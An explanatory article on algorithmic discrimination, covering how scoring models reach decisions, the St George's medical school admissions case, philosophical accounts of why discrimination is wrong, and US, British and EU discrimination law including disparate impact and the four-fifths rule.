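# Training AI Systems to Avoid Wrongful and Unlawful Discrimination

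## How written rules and learned systems make decisions about people

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system that makes or guides decisions about people disadvantages some of them by race, sex, age, religion, disability or a similar trait. These traits are called protected attributes because law or morality restricts treating people differently based on them. Banks use computer systems to choose borrowers, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Many of these systems learn from records of past cases, and many researchers now study how to train them not to discriminate.

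Not every use of a protected attribute is objectionable. *Fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, gives two examples. A US lender breaks the law by taking an applicant's sex into account, but it is ordinary medical practice for a doctor to take a patient's sex into account when considering breast cancer, because the disease is far more common in women. Distinguishing between such cases is a matter for ethics and law, and both require an understanding of how a system gets from a person's details to a decision.

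### From application to decision

A mortgage applicant gives the bank their income, debts, payment history and the value of the house. The bank's software turns these inputs into a score, usually an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and compares it with a threshold. The bank lends if the score is above the threshold and refuses if it is below, though a loan officer may make the final decision. Some systems produce only a yes or a no, and others produce a number between 0 and 1, but nearly all have inputs, a score, a threshold and a decision.

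The older way to build such a system is to write down a rule, such as "refuse if income is below £25,000". The score here is the income, and somebody chose both what to measure and where to set the cutoff. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes rule-based AI as this method on a larger scale, in which programmers put explicit facts and rules into software with the help of experts in the field.

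A learned system reaches the same kind of decision without anyone writing the line. The bank collects the files of past borrowers, which become the training data. Each file contains features, meaning the inputs that the model may use, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict: "repaid" or "defaulted". A training procedure then looks for the combination of features that best predicts the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in common use, the model multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

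s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The model then converts the sum, s, into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training algorithm starts with arbitrary weights. It compares p with the label for every past borrower, shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the total error, and repeats until the error stops falling.

Suppose that training ends with b = −0.2, a weight of 0.06 for every £1,000 of income and a weight of −0.8 for every missed payment. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has never missed a payment gets s = 1.6, so p = 0.83. One missed payment lowers p to 0.69, and two lower it to 0.50. If the bank lends only above 0.8, only the applicant with no missed payments gets the mortgage. A missed payment lowers the score as much as earning about £13,000 less, a figure that came from training on the old files and that nobody at the bank chose. Larger models, such as neural networks, have thousands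 or billions of interacting weights, most of which have no meaning that a person could put into words.

A risk score describes a group of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that when a model gives someone a 70% chance of reoffending, it may be accurate if seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even if this person never does. A phone's face-recognition lock is different because it identifies an individual, who either is the owner or is not.

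### Right and wrong predictions

Once the bank sets a threshold, every probability becomes a yes-or-no prediction, and each prediction turns out right or wrong. Imagine 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 800 repaid. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question, is 80%. The bank runs its model over the old files and gets these results:

| | Repaid (800) | Defaulted (200) |
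|---|---|---|
| Model predicts repayment | 720 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Model predicts default | 80 false negatives | 140 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters the model predicted would repay, 60 out of 200, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of actual repayers it predicted would default, 80 out of 800, or 10%. People mix up the denominators. Dividing the 60 false positives by the 780 people who received a positive prediction gives about 8%, which is the share of positive predictions that were wrong.

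Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A stricter bank might approve only 600 of the repayers and 20 of the defaulters, which lowers its false positive rate to 10% and raises its false negative rate to 25%. No threshold eliminates both types of error in an imperfect model, so whoever sets it also decides who bears the mistakes.

"Positive" means that the person has the outcome the tool is built to predict, whether or not that outcome is welcome. When a lender predicts repayment, a false negative hurts the applicant, who would have repaid but gets no loan. In a tool that predicts reoffending, the harmful error is a false positive, because a person who would not have reoffended may stay in jail.

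All of these quantities, including base rates, can differ between groups, and some of the differences have historical causes. American banks long refused loans or charged more for them in certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. *Fairness* cites Federal Reserve figures for 2019 in which white families held on average 7.8 times the wealth of Black families. A model that predicts repayment from bank balances will reflect that gap even if race is not one of its inputs.

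### The admissions program at St George's

The best-documented early case of a discriminating program comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, and it involved no machine learning in the modern sense. In the 1980s the school had around twelve applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed, so most rejections came at the first reading of the forms. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial whose text the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives these figures.

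Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, set out in the 1970s to automate the first reading of applications. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the school had both the program and the human assessors grade the applicants, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

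The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the surname and the place of birth. The penalty for a non-European name could be 15 points, and the penalty for being a woman averaged three. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications on a screen. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking Evans to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, which produced a score of 19, and then the same candidate as female and non-Caucasian, which produced 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, which does not fit this scale, but the 15 and three points add up to exactly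 the 18-point difference that Collier saw. That match is good corroboration for a recollection written down 34 years later.

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law against race discrimination. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament, in an answer recorded in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. (IEEE Spectrum also gives 60, but out of 2,500 applicants.) That is 3% of the 2,000 applicants, or about one for every eight of the roughly 500 interviews the school gave each year.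 The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so the discrimination in the St George's admissions program was not obvious from its student body. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) offers a partial explanation. Many non-white students had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results are out. About 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. These students had the grades, but the program had not selected them.

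It is less clear how much the school knew, because its account is hard to reconcile with two others. Younge reports that St George's maintained that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that no review had raised the point. According to Collier, a senior committee examined the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and when Evans complained internally in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. IEEE Spectrum also describes an internal review in which staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces and Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal.

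St George's shows why written rules should not be assumed to be the safe alternative. The school's evidence that the program worked was its 90 to 95% agreement with the old selectors, but that agreement was equally a measure of how faithfully the program copied their prejudice. Discrimination by a panel of assessors is hard to prove because they can always give some other reason for turning a candidate down. This case was unusual because the penalty was a number in the program that investigators could read.

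### When nobody wrote the rule

Accounts of the case differ on whether the program "learned". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) treats the old admission files as training data that showed the program which characteristics were associated with admission. According to the commission's own report, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote, Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match. The commission was closer to the events, and its version makes the case more instructive. Franglen altered weights until the output matched the selectors' decisions, as a training procedure now does automatically. Because he did this by hand, he had to type in a penalty for being female and another for being non-Caucasian.

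A learned system can apply a harmful rule that nobody wrote, so an investigator has no author to question. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) recounts that a résumé-ranking tool Amazon was developing in 2017 penalised wording that revealed an applicant's sex, such as mentions of belonging to a women's chess team or attending a women's college. In 2013, researchers found that Google's search page showed more advertisements hinting at an arrest record beside African-American-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the system learned this from which advertisements people clicked.

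The rule may also be spread across several inputs. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that discovers that 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company deliberately uses this combination to hide its discrimination. A training procedure can produce a similar combination without anyone intending it, and an auditor who checked each input separately would see only a car, a postcode and a date of birth. Inputs that stand in for a protected attribute in this way are called proxies, and a model with hundreds of features can divide a penalty among all of them, so that each adds only a small part.

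When Collier told Franglen that the program at St George's was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse", so a person had changed its weights. By contrast, when a bank retrains its model every few months on new files, every weight may change at once. A test that finds no discrimination in the spring model is therefore only weak evidence that the autumn model doesn't discriminate.

Written programs and learned systems differ in readability only by degree. A small logistic regression is as readable as Franglen's program, and a program's readability protects nobody if it goes unread, as many of the staff at St George's had no idea what theirs contained. Learned systems have one advantage over a panel of assessors, since anyone with access can run thousands of altered applications through them and compare the results. Collier's experiment with the two scores was a paired test of this kind,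 using two applications that were identical except for the signal of a protected attribute. It worked because the program had fields for race and sex. A résumé model without those fields has nothing so simple to switch, so an indirect signal such as chess team membership can continue to affect the score.

A designer who cannot find the harmful rule and delete it has to work through other choices. The first is the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. A bank can train its model to predict which borrowers repaid or which applicants its loan officers approved, and the second option copies the officers much as Franglen copied the selectors. The designer also chooses whose files to use as data, from which years, and how many from each group. The choice of features matters because an input can be informative for some people and misleading for others. *Fairness* gives the example of recommendation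 letters, which may predict well for applicants whose mentors know the American conventions for such letters and badly for applicants from abroad. Someone also has to set the threshold and decide whether it is the same for everyone, then choose which errors to test for, in which groups, and how often to repeat the tests once the system is in use. The developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it to decide about people, often divide these choices, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible for the result.

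### Decisions from free text

Large language models don't fit this scheme neatly. Developers train them on large amounts of text and then, in post-training, teach them to follow instructions and norms. A recruiter can paste forty résumés into one and ask for the best five, though nobody has listed features or trained the model on labels for this task. There may be no visible score, and the only threshold is the request for five. The recruiter can add an instruction to ignore the applicants' sex, which looks like a written rule, but whether the output complies depends on learned weights that the recruiter cannot inspect.

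Free text also contains many signals that a form might leave out, such as a person's name. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with names like "Emily" or "Greg" drew 50% more callbacks than those with names like "Lakisha" or "Jamal". *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) applies this method to language models that help patients choose a doctor, where bias could harm the doctors. A model might reproduce the human pattern from its training text, be neutral as a result of post-training, overcorrect and favour the other group, or decline to choose. The paper argues that when two doctors differ only in name, declining is easier to defend than silently choosing based on the names.

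## What makes discrimination morally wrong

In the broadest sense, to discriminate is to tell things apart, as any model that sorts likely repayers from likely defaulters must do. Moral philosophers use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition on which an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. An employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women meets this definition, but so does an airline that turns away would-be pilots with poor eyesight, which few people object to. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether an act is wrong, and the law adds its own tests.

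### Disadvantage and trait

Even if the fired woman soon finds a better-paid job, her old employer still discriminated against her. "Disadvantage" therefore has to mean a loss in some particular respect, which philosophers call a local disadvantage, rather than a worse life overall. A ban on women doing dangerous work may keep them safer, but it also disadvantages them locally by taking away their authority to decide for themselves. An employer can also discriminate without treating anyone else better. If all his staff are women and he fires one for being a woman, the relevant comparison is with how he would have treated her if she had been a man.

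It is harder to say which traits count. One proposal, that any trait counts if it is irrelevant to the decision-maker's purpose, fits poorly with ordinary usage. An employer who hires only relatives relies on an irrelevant trait, and one who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin relies on nothing relevant, but people don't ordinarily call either discrimination. Thomsen (2015), in *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, imagines a factory owner who draws lots to decide which half of the staff to dismiss. By chance, every woman loses her job, which looks terrible even though sex played no part in the decision.

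The proposal also misses cases where a trait is relevant but using it is still wrong. A restaurant owner with racist customers may lose money by hiring Black waiters. Race is then relevant to profit, but refusing to hire them is still discrimination. The same problem arises in machine learning, because models are trained to use any input that helps predict the label. If the label were sales per waiter, race might predict it well, and the owner would be just as wrong to act on the prediction.

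Other philosophers limit the list to traits that people cannot change, which wrongly leaves out religion. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen limits it to socially salient groups, meaning those whose perceived membership shapes how people interact across many areas of life. Groups defined by race or sex qualify, but those defined by star sign or eye colour do not. This test covers men as well as women. A rival view counts only disadvantaged groups, so nobody could discriminate against men as such.

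### Two readings of "because of"

On the motivational reading, a decision-maker treats someone worse "because of" a trait only if they think of the person as having that trait and this is one of their reasons. The reason need not be hostile or the main one. An employer who fires a woman of a certain age because he expects her to become pregnant still discriminates, even if he cares only about keeping his workplace fully staffed. Garcia (2018) sets a stricter condition in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, arguing that racial discrimination is wrongful when someone's racist attitudes taint it.

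On the explanatory reading, the trait only has to explain the treatment, whether or not anybody had it in mind. The usual test is whether an employer who fired a woman would have fired her if she had not been a woman. The test can give the wrong answer when there are two sufficient causes. If a senior manager was about to dismiss the woman for leaking trade secrets, she would have lost her job anyway, but the man who fired her for being a woman still discriminated. The philosopher Lily Hu also argues that the test is circular.

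A model has no motives, so on the motivational reading it cannot discriminate, and only the people who build or use it can. This would matter little at St George's, since Franglen typed in the penalties himself. But suppose a résumé model learns to lower the scores of applicants from women's colleges, and nobody at the company wanted this or noticed it. This is discrimination on the explanatory reading if sex explains the lower scores, but not on the motivational reading. Ordinary moral reactions seem to fit the motivational reading better. The psychology paper *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* attributes the difference in outrage to a belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced.

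The choice of reading also determines whether neutral rules can discriminate. In another of Thomsen's cases, the factory owner installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 cm tall can use, and dismisses everyone shorter. If the workers have typical northern European heights, about 24% of the men and 92% of the women would lose their jobs. The owner never thought about sex, but sex still explains who is dismissed. This is indirect discrimination. In direct discrimination, the explanation includes someone thinking of the victim as a woman.

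The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson doubts that indirect discrimination is really discrimination. He argues that if disadvantaging a group by any causal route counts as discrimination, then a state that fails to increase funding for middle schools discriminates against every group whose children would have gained most. He regards laws against indirect discrimination as a useful tool for reducing inequality. Cossette-Lefebvre (2020) replies in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that people have strong intuitions that some neutral rules do discriminate, even when those rules do not stem from earlier direct discrimination.

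Discrimination by learned systems is even harder to classify as direct or indirect. If all women were shorter than 175 cm and all men taller, a height rule would sort people exactly as a rule about sex would, without mentioning sex. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category, because the system tracks a group closely without representing it.

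### Harm

If discrimination is not wrong by definition, the obvious explanation for why it is wrong is harm, since it usually leaves its victims worse off. Making people worse off is wrong unless something justifies it, and more seriously wrong when they are already badly off through no fault of their own. So discrimination is wrong when it harms people without justification, and worst when it falls on groups that many other people also mistreat. Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version of this account that gives extra weight to the worst off and adjusts for what people deserve.

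The standard counterexample is a sexist dismissal that harms no one. The employer hides his motive behind a convincing story about poor performance, the woman finds a better job, and the position of other women does not change. Most people still think he wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that the employer has shown a bad character without doing anything impermissible. Richard Arneson suggests instead that people should follow a rule against discrimination even in harmless cases, because they would do more harm by judging each case themselves. That is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't explain the intuition that the employer wronged this woman, because it treats the wrong as a breach of a useful policy.

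Critics add that one employer's contribution to a group's disadvantage is usually too small to matter. This objection is weaker for a lender that uses a single model to price a million loans, because its contribution can be much larger.

### Disrespect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Eidelson's alternative, in which each person's interests have equal moral weight and respecting people means giving their interests that weight when deciding what to do. Someone who discounts a woman's interests because she is a woman fails to respect her, since her sex is no reason to discount them. On this view, the harmless dismissal is wrong because of how the employer reasoned.

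Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argues that whether an act is disrespectful depends on what it expresses. In her view, an act demeans people if it marks them as having lower worth, given a society's history and conventions, and the person acting has power over them. Intentions don't matter, which makes the view easier to apply to software. Reinhardt applies it to algorithms in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* and argues that algorithms can demean people even if those people don't perceive it.

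A general argument about motives is a problem for Eidelson's version. Rescuing a drowning person in the hope of a reward is still permissible, so bad reasons seem to reflect on the person acting without affecting whether the act is permissible. Thomsen (2023) makes a similar point about discrimination in *No Disrespect*, arguing that people may just dislike the disrespectful employer's character. Eidelson's defenders reply that discrimination is an exception, since employers may dismiss staff for many reasons, but the reason "because she is a woman" makes an otherwise permissible dismissal wrong.

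Critics of Hellman describe a tourist who repeats a foreign slur without knowing what it means. If nobody is hurt and the tourist was not careless, it is hard to find a wrong, and if somebody is hurt, the harm explains why the act was wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni, who also defends an expressive account, replies that demeaning treatment causes a distinct harm by denying people recognition of who they are. This is plausible, but it brings the account much closer to the harm view.

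### Subordination and lost freedom

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, and that it can do so in at least three ways, any one of which is enough. It can help keep a group subordinate, with less power and consideration than others and with institutions built around other people's needs. It can take away deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to live or work without having to treat one's race or sex as a drawback. Or it can deny someone a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, a full participant in society.

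Moreau's theory grew partly out of an exchange with Lippert-Rasmussen, who had objected that some wrongful discrimination leaves deliberative freedom intact. In *Moreau on Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) accepts that this objection no longer works, because subordination or the loss of a basic good can explain those cases. The essay's harder objection is that the badness of a pattern of subordination may not explain why a single act is wrong. In the last days of apartheid, an outrageous and absurd act of racial discrimination might have weakened subordination by helping to discredit the system, but it would surely still have wronged its victim. Moreau could reply that the victim lost freedom or a basic good. Other critics doubt that these wrongs are separate from subordination, since losing a basic good seems to matter here mainly because it lowers a person's standing.

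### An accurate model that charges one group more

A hypothetical lender makes one-year loans of £10,000 to two groups of equal size. In group A, 5% of borrowers default, and in group B, 10% do. Defaulters repay nothing. Ignoring other costs, the lender breaks even when (1 − d)(1 + r) = 1, where d is the default rate and r the interest rate, so r = d/(1 − d). It therefore charges each borrower £526 in interest in A and £1,111 in B. The lender's model of default risk is accurate and nobody there dislikes group B, but the nine out of ten borrowers in B who repay their loans are charged £585 more than borrowers in A because a larger share of their group defaults.

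This is statistical discrimination, the use of a group trait as evidence about something else. On the harm account, whether it is wrong depends on the alternatives. A single price of £811 would also break even, saving each borrower in group B £300 and costing each borrower in group A £285. If group B is already worse off through no fault of its own, the exchange looks worthwhile. But a competitor could then offer group A its old price and leave the first lender with the losses, so the remedy may require a law binding every lender. Cheaper credit can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Eidelson (2021) points out in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that if a bank relaxes its criteria and many of the new borrowers lose their homes, they may end up worse off than if it had refused them.

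The disrespect accounts give different results on the same facts. A lender that would charge any group with a 10% default rate the same price has not obviously discounted anyone's interests, so Eidelson's test gives little ground for complaint. Hellman's may give more, because an explicit surcharge for Black borrowers, in a country that long practised redlining, plausibly demeans them even if it is accurate. If the model reaches the same prices through hundreds of other inputs, the case for calling it demeaning is weaker, though the borrowers pay just as much. For Moreau, the purpose of the loan matters. A surcharge that keeps a group from owning homes can sustain its subordination and may deny its members a basic good, which is harder to say of a surcharge on a holiday loan.

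A reliable borrower in group B can object more directly that the lender should judge her as an individual. No lender can literally do this. A lender that ignores her group and looks at her income and missed payments is still basing its prediction on other people with similar incomes and payment records. Adding more inputs makes the comparison group smaller, but it still consists of other people.

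A more defensible version of the complaint separates what a person has done from what has happened to her. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) objects to tools for predicting reoffending that raise a person's score for financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence or the crimes of relatives, as if these settled what the person will do. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham) likewise argues that algorithmic decisions can fail to respect people enough as individuals, and that decision-makers can use a system to distance themselves from acts they would otherwise have to defend. The distinction is not sharp, since a person may miss payments because she lost her job, but it explains why penalizing someone for her own missed payments seems fairer than penalizing her for belonging to a group.

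Predictions can also be accurate partly because of the discrimination. Eidelson describes how employers who take race as a sign of skill give the people they exclude less reason to acquire skills, and the employers' belief then matches the data. Even without this feedback loop, accurate selection reproduces what he calls patterned inequality, the tendency of bad outcomes to cluster by race or sex. An employer who knew exactly who would perform best and hired them would still hire fewer people from groups with worse past opportunities. A real model selects even fewer, because strong candidates from those groups tend to look less like other strong candidates on paper. The objection is to the clustering and the stereotypes, isolation and lost opportunity that follow from it, and it applies even if the decision-maker has wronged no individual applicant.

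Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, concludes that the prospects for any single account of what makes discrimination wrong are "bleak". Harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but they explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithmic discrimination less well. For example, a recruiter who sincerely rejects sexism but unconsciously reacts to women's names may do as much harm as an open sexist. Yet most people would blame the recruiter less, and it is unclear whether the recruiter has decided to discount anyone's interests.

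Defenders of the respect-based accounts can extend them by appealing to negligence. Moreau argues that someone who never considers how a neutral rule affects a disadvantaged group fails to treat its members' interests as equal to other people's. Cossette-Lefebvre's *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?* also combines negligence with structural disadvantage. This approach suits learned systems fairly well because it attributes the wrong to a failure by people, such as a lender's failure to check how its prices differed between groups.

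### Compounding past injustice

Hellman's second theory concerns the history behind the data. She introduced it to explain what is wrong with indirect discrimination, and *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) extends it to machine learning. A person or institution compounds an injustice by using the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim even worse off. Her simplest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, since abused women are more likely to die during the policy, but it adds a financial loss to the harm she has already suffered.

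In another example, employers have repeatedly turned Darnell down because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender wants to avoid penalising him for his income, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment and settles on credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination has probably damaged all of these too, so the lender still penalises him for its effects. Cleaning the data would not help, because every entry in his file is already correct.

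For Hellman, this is a reason against the decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a person may leave a violent partner even if the violence stems from abuse that the partner suffered. She accepts that in hiring and lending, the principle may change the outcome only for applicants just below the cutoff.

Eidelson doubts that there is any such wrong. Suppose a prison refuses a man early release because a personality test shows a tendency to violence, which he developed because he was abused as a child. The prison would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks it owes him only what it owes any equally dangerous and unfortunate prisoner. The principle also misses cases it ought to cover. Height requirements for prison guards exclude many women, but no injustice made women shorter, and Hellman concedes that her principle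 does not cover such requirements.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that the examples are better explained by a simpler duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* adds that algorithmic decisions rarely breach some versions of Hellman's duty. In reply to Eidelson, Hellman has suggested that they may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson's prison case seems to count against the principle as a general explanation of indirect discrimination, because income and work history would predict repayment even in a just society. It is a weaker defence of the insurer, which bases its decision on the abuse itself.

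The disagreement affects what a lender would need to find out. On Hellman's view, it matters why a predictor differs between groups, although she thinks a well-supported supposition is enough. On Eidelson's view, the lender should ask how its decisions will affect the existing pattern. Hellman recommends designing the training procedure to search for predictors that are about as accurate but produce a smaller disparity. If accuracy drops a lot as a result, she takes this as a sign that the model was relying on the effects of injustice, though differences with innocent causes could produce the same drop.

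## What the law forbids

Courts can decide a discrimination case without settling why discrimination is wrong. They apply tests that a claimant can meet with documents and figures. Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the US) means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the US) means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Each statute covers only certain attributes and fields, such as jobs, housing or credit, so the same model can be lawful in one use and unlawful in another.

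### Treating someone worse because of the attribute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on workplace discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The claimant has to show intent, but an employer who takes sex into account acts with intent even without hostility toward women.

Accurate statistics about a group are not a defence to discrimination against its members. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay almost 15% more than men into the pension fund because women on average live longer. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer because Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in *Test-Achats* (2011), which ended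 separate insurance premiums for men and women. If groups A and B in the earlier lending example were races, a US lender could not openly use them to set its prices, however well they predicted default.

British law doesn't require intent at all. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, which at the time meant 65 for men and 60 for women. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners and bore men no ill will, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. In Britain and the EU, a defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as genuine requirements of a job. (Age is different, since British law does allow employers to justify treating people differently because of it.)

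### The three steps of disparate impact

The American test for whether a neutral rule discriminates began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade the requirements anyway because they worked as "built-in headwinds" against minority groups.

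The finding about intent was generous to the company. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, says that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, and a case now goes through three steps:

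1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves its purpose with a smaller disparity.

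The requirement that a claimant identify a particular practice comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the better jobs mostly to white ones, and the Court held that this comparison was not enough. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Because a learned model can spread a penalty over hundreds of inputs, an applicant may be able to use this rule to challenge the model's score without identifying the weights responsible.

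At the second step, an employer usually defends a test with a validation study, which compares people's scores with their later performance. Such a study is only as good as its measure of performance. St George's could have "validated" its biased program by citing the program's agreement with the old selectors.

The third step may matter more for learned systems than it did for paper tests. Writing and validating a new intelligence test takes years, but a developer can train many versions of a model and compare their accuracy and disparities.

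### The four-fifths rule

The statute doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be. The usual rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the guidelines with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

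Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the employer's model selects 30 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, and 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. If the model had selected 25 women, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the agencies would generally not have seen a problem.

Selecting four more women would have changed the result, because the ratio can depend heavily on luck in small groups. If men and women had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap as large as 30 against 21 would occur about 7% of the time. With 300 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, the ratio is again 0.70, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Under the guidelines, differences based on small numbers may not count, and differences smaller than the rule requires may count if they are both statistically and practically significant. For example,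 a model that selects 3,000 of 5,000 men and 2,550 of 5,000 women passes the rule with a ratio of 0.85, but it selects 450 fewer women than men.

The ratio can also be misleading when most people pass. If a model approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the model rejects people in the second group five times as often.

Under the guidelines, the agencies usually don't examine the individual parts of a hiring process if its final results are balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected balanced final results as a defence. Black candidates had passed a written exam at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Black candidates who failed the exam could still sue. By the same logic, an employer whose résumé model screens out too many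 women cannot defend it by favouring women at the interview.

The four-fifths rule is a guide to enforcement, not the definition of disparate impact, but software can obscure the difference. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for testing models, uses "disparate impact" as the name for the ratio itself. Training a model to reach a ratio of 0.81 does not by itself make it lawful, and a model with a ratio of 0.70 may be lawful if the employer can justify it.

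### Proportionality in Britain and the EU

Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, a claimant first identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone but puts people who share an attribute, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The employer then has to show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU equality directives similarly require a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Courts ask whether the aim is genuine, whether the rule helps to achieve it, and whether a less harmful rule would do. British courts also ask whether the benefit is worth the harm to the group.

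The factory owner in the earlier example, who dismissed everyone too short for the new assembly belts, might say that the belts raise output. An American claimant would have to identify an alternative, such as adjustable belts, and show that it served the owner's purpose. In Britain the owner would have to explain why adjustable belts would not serve his purpose. Even if he could, a British court might still find that the extra output did not justify so many dismissals. The three American steps do not include this weighing.

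European law has no four-fifths rule, and two earlier cases make it easier to challenge an opaque system. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority civil servants failed a promotion assessment more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference and needed to show only a link between the assessment and the disadvantage. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that says its model is too complicated to explain could therefore help the claimant.

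### When a learned proxy is direct discrimination

Lawyers usually apply the test for indirect discrimination to a model that has no field for sex or race. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that using some of these models is direct discrimination under British and EU law. If they are right, the defendant in such a case cannot use justification as a defence.

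Their argument starts from two kinds of human case. In one, the criterion for a decision is inseparable from a protected attribute, as pension age was from sex in the Eastleigh pool case. In the other, prejudice affects someone's decision, perhaps without their knowing it, and British courts treat this as direct discrimination too. A model resembles the first kind if it relies on an input, or a combination of inputs, that picks out a protected group, and the second if it learned from prejudiced people's decisions.

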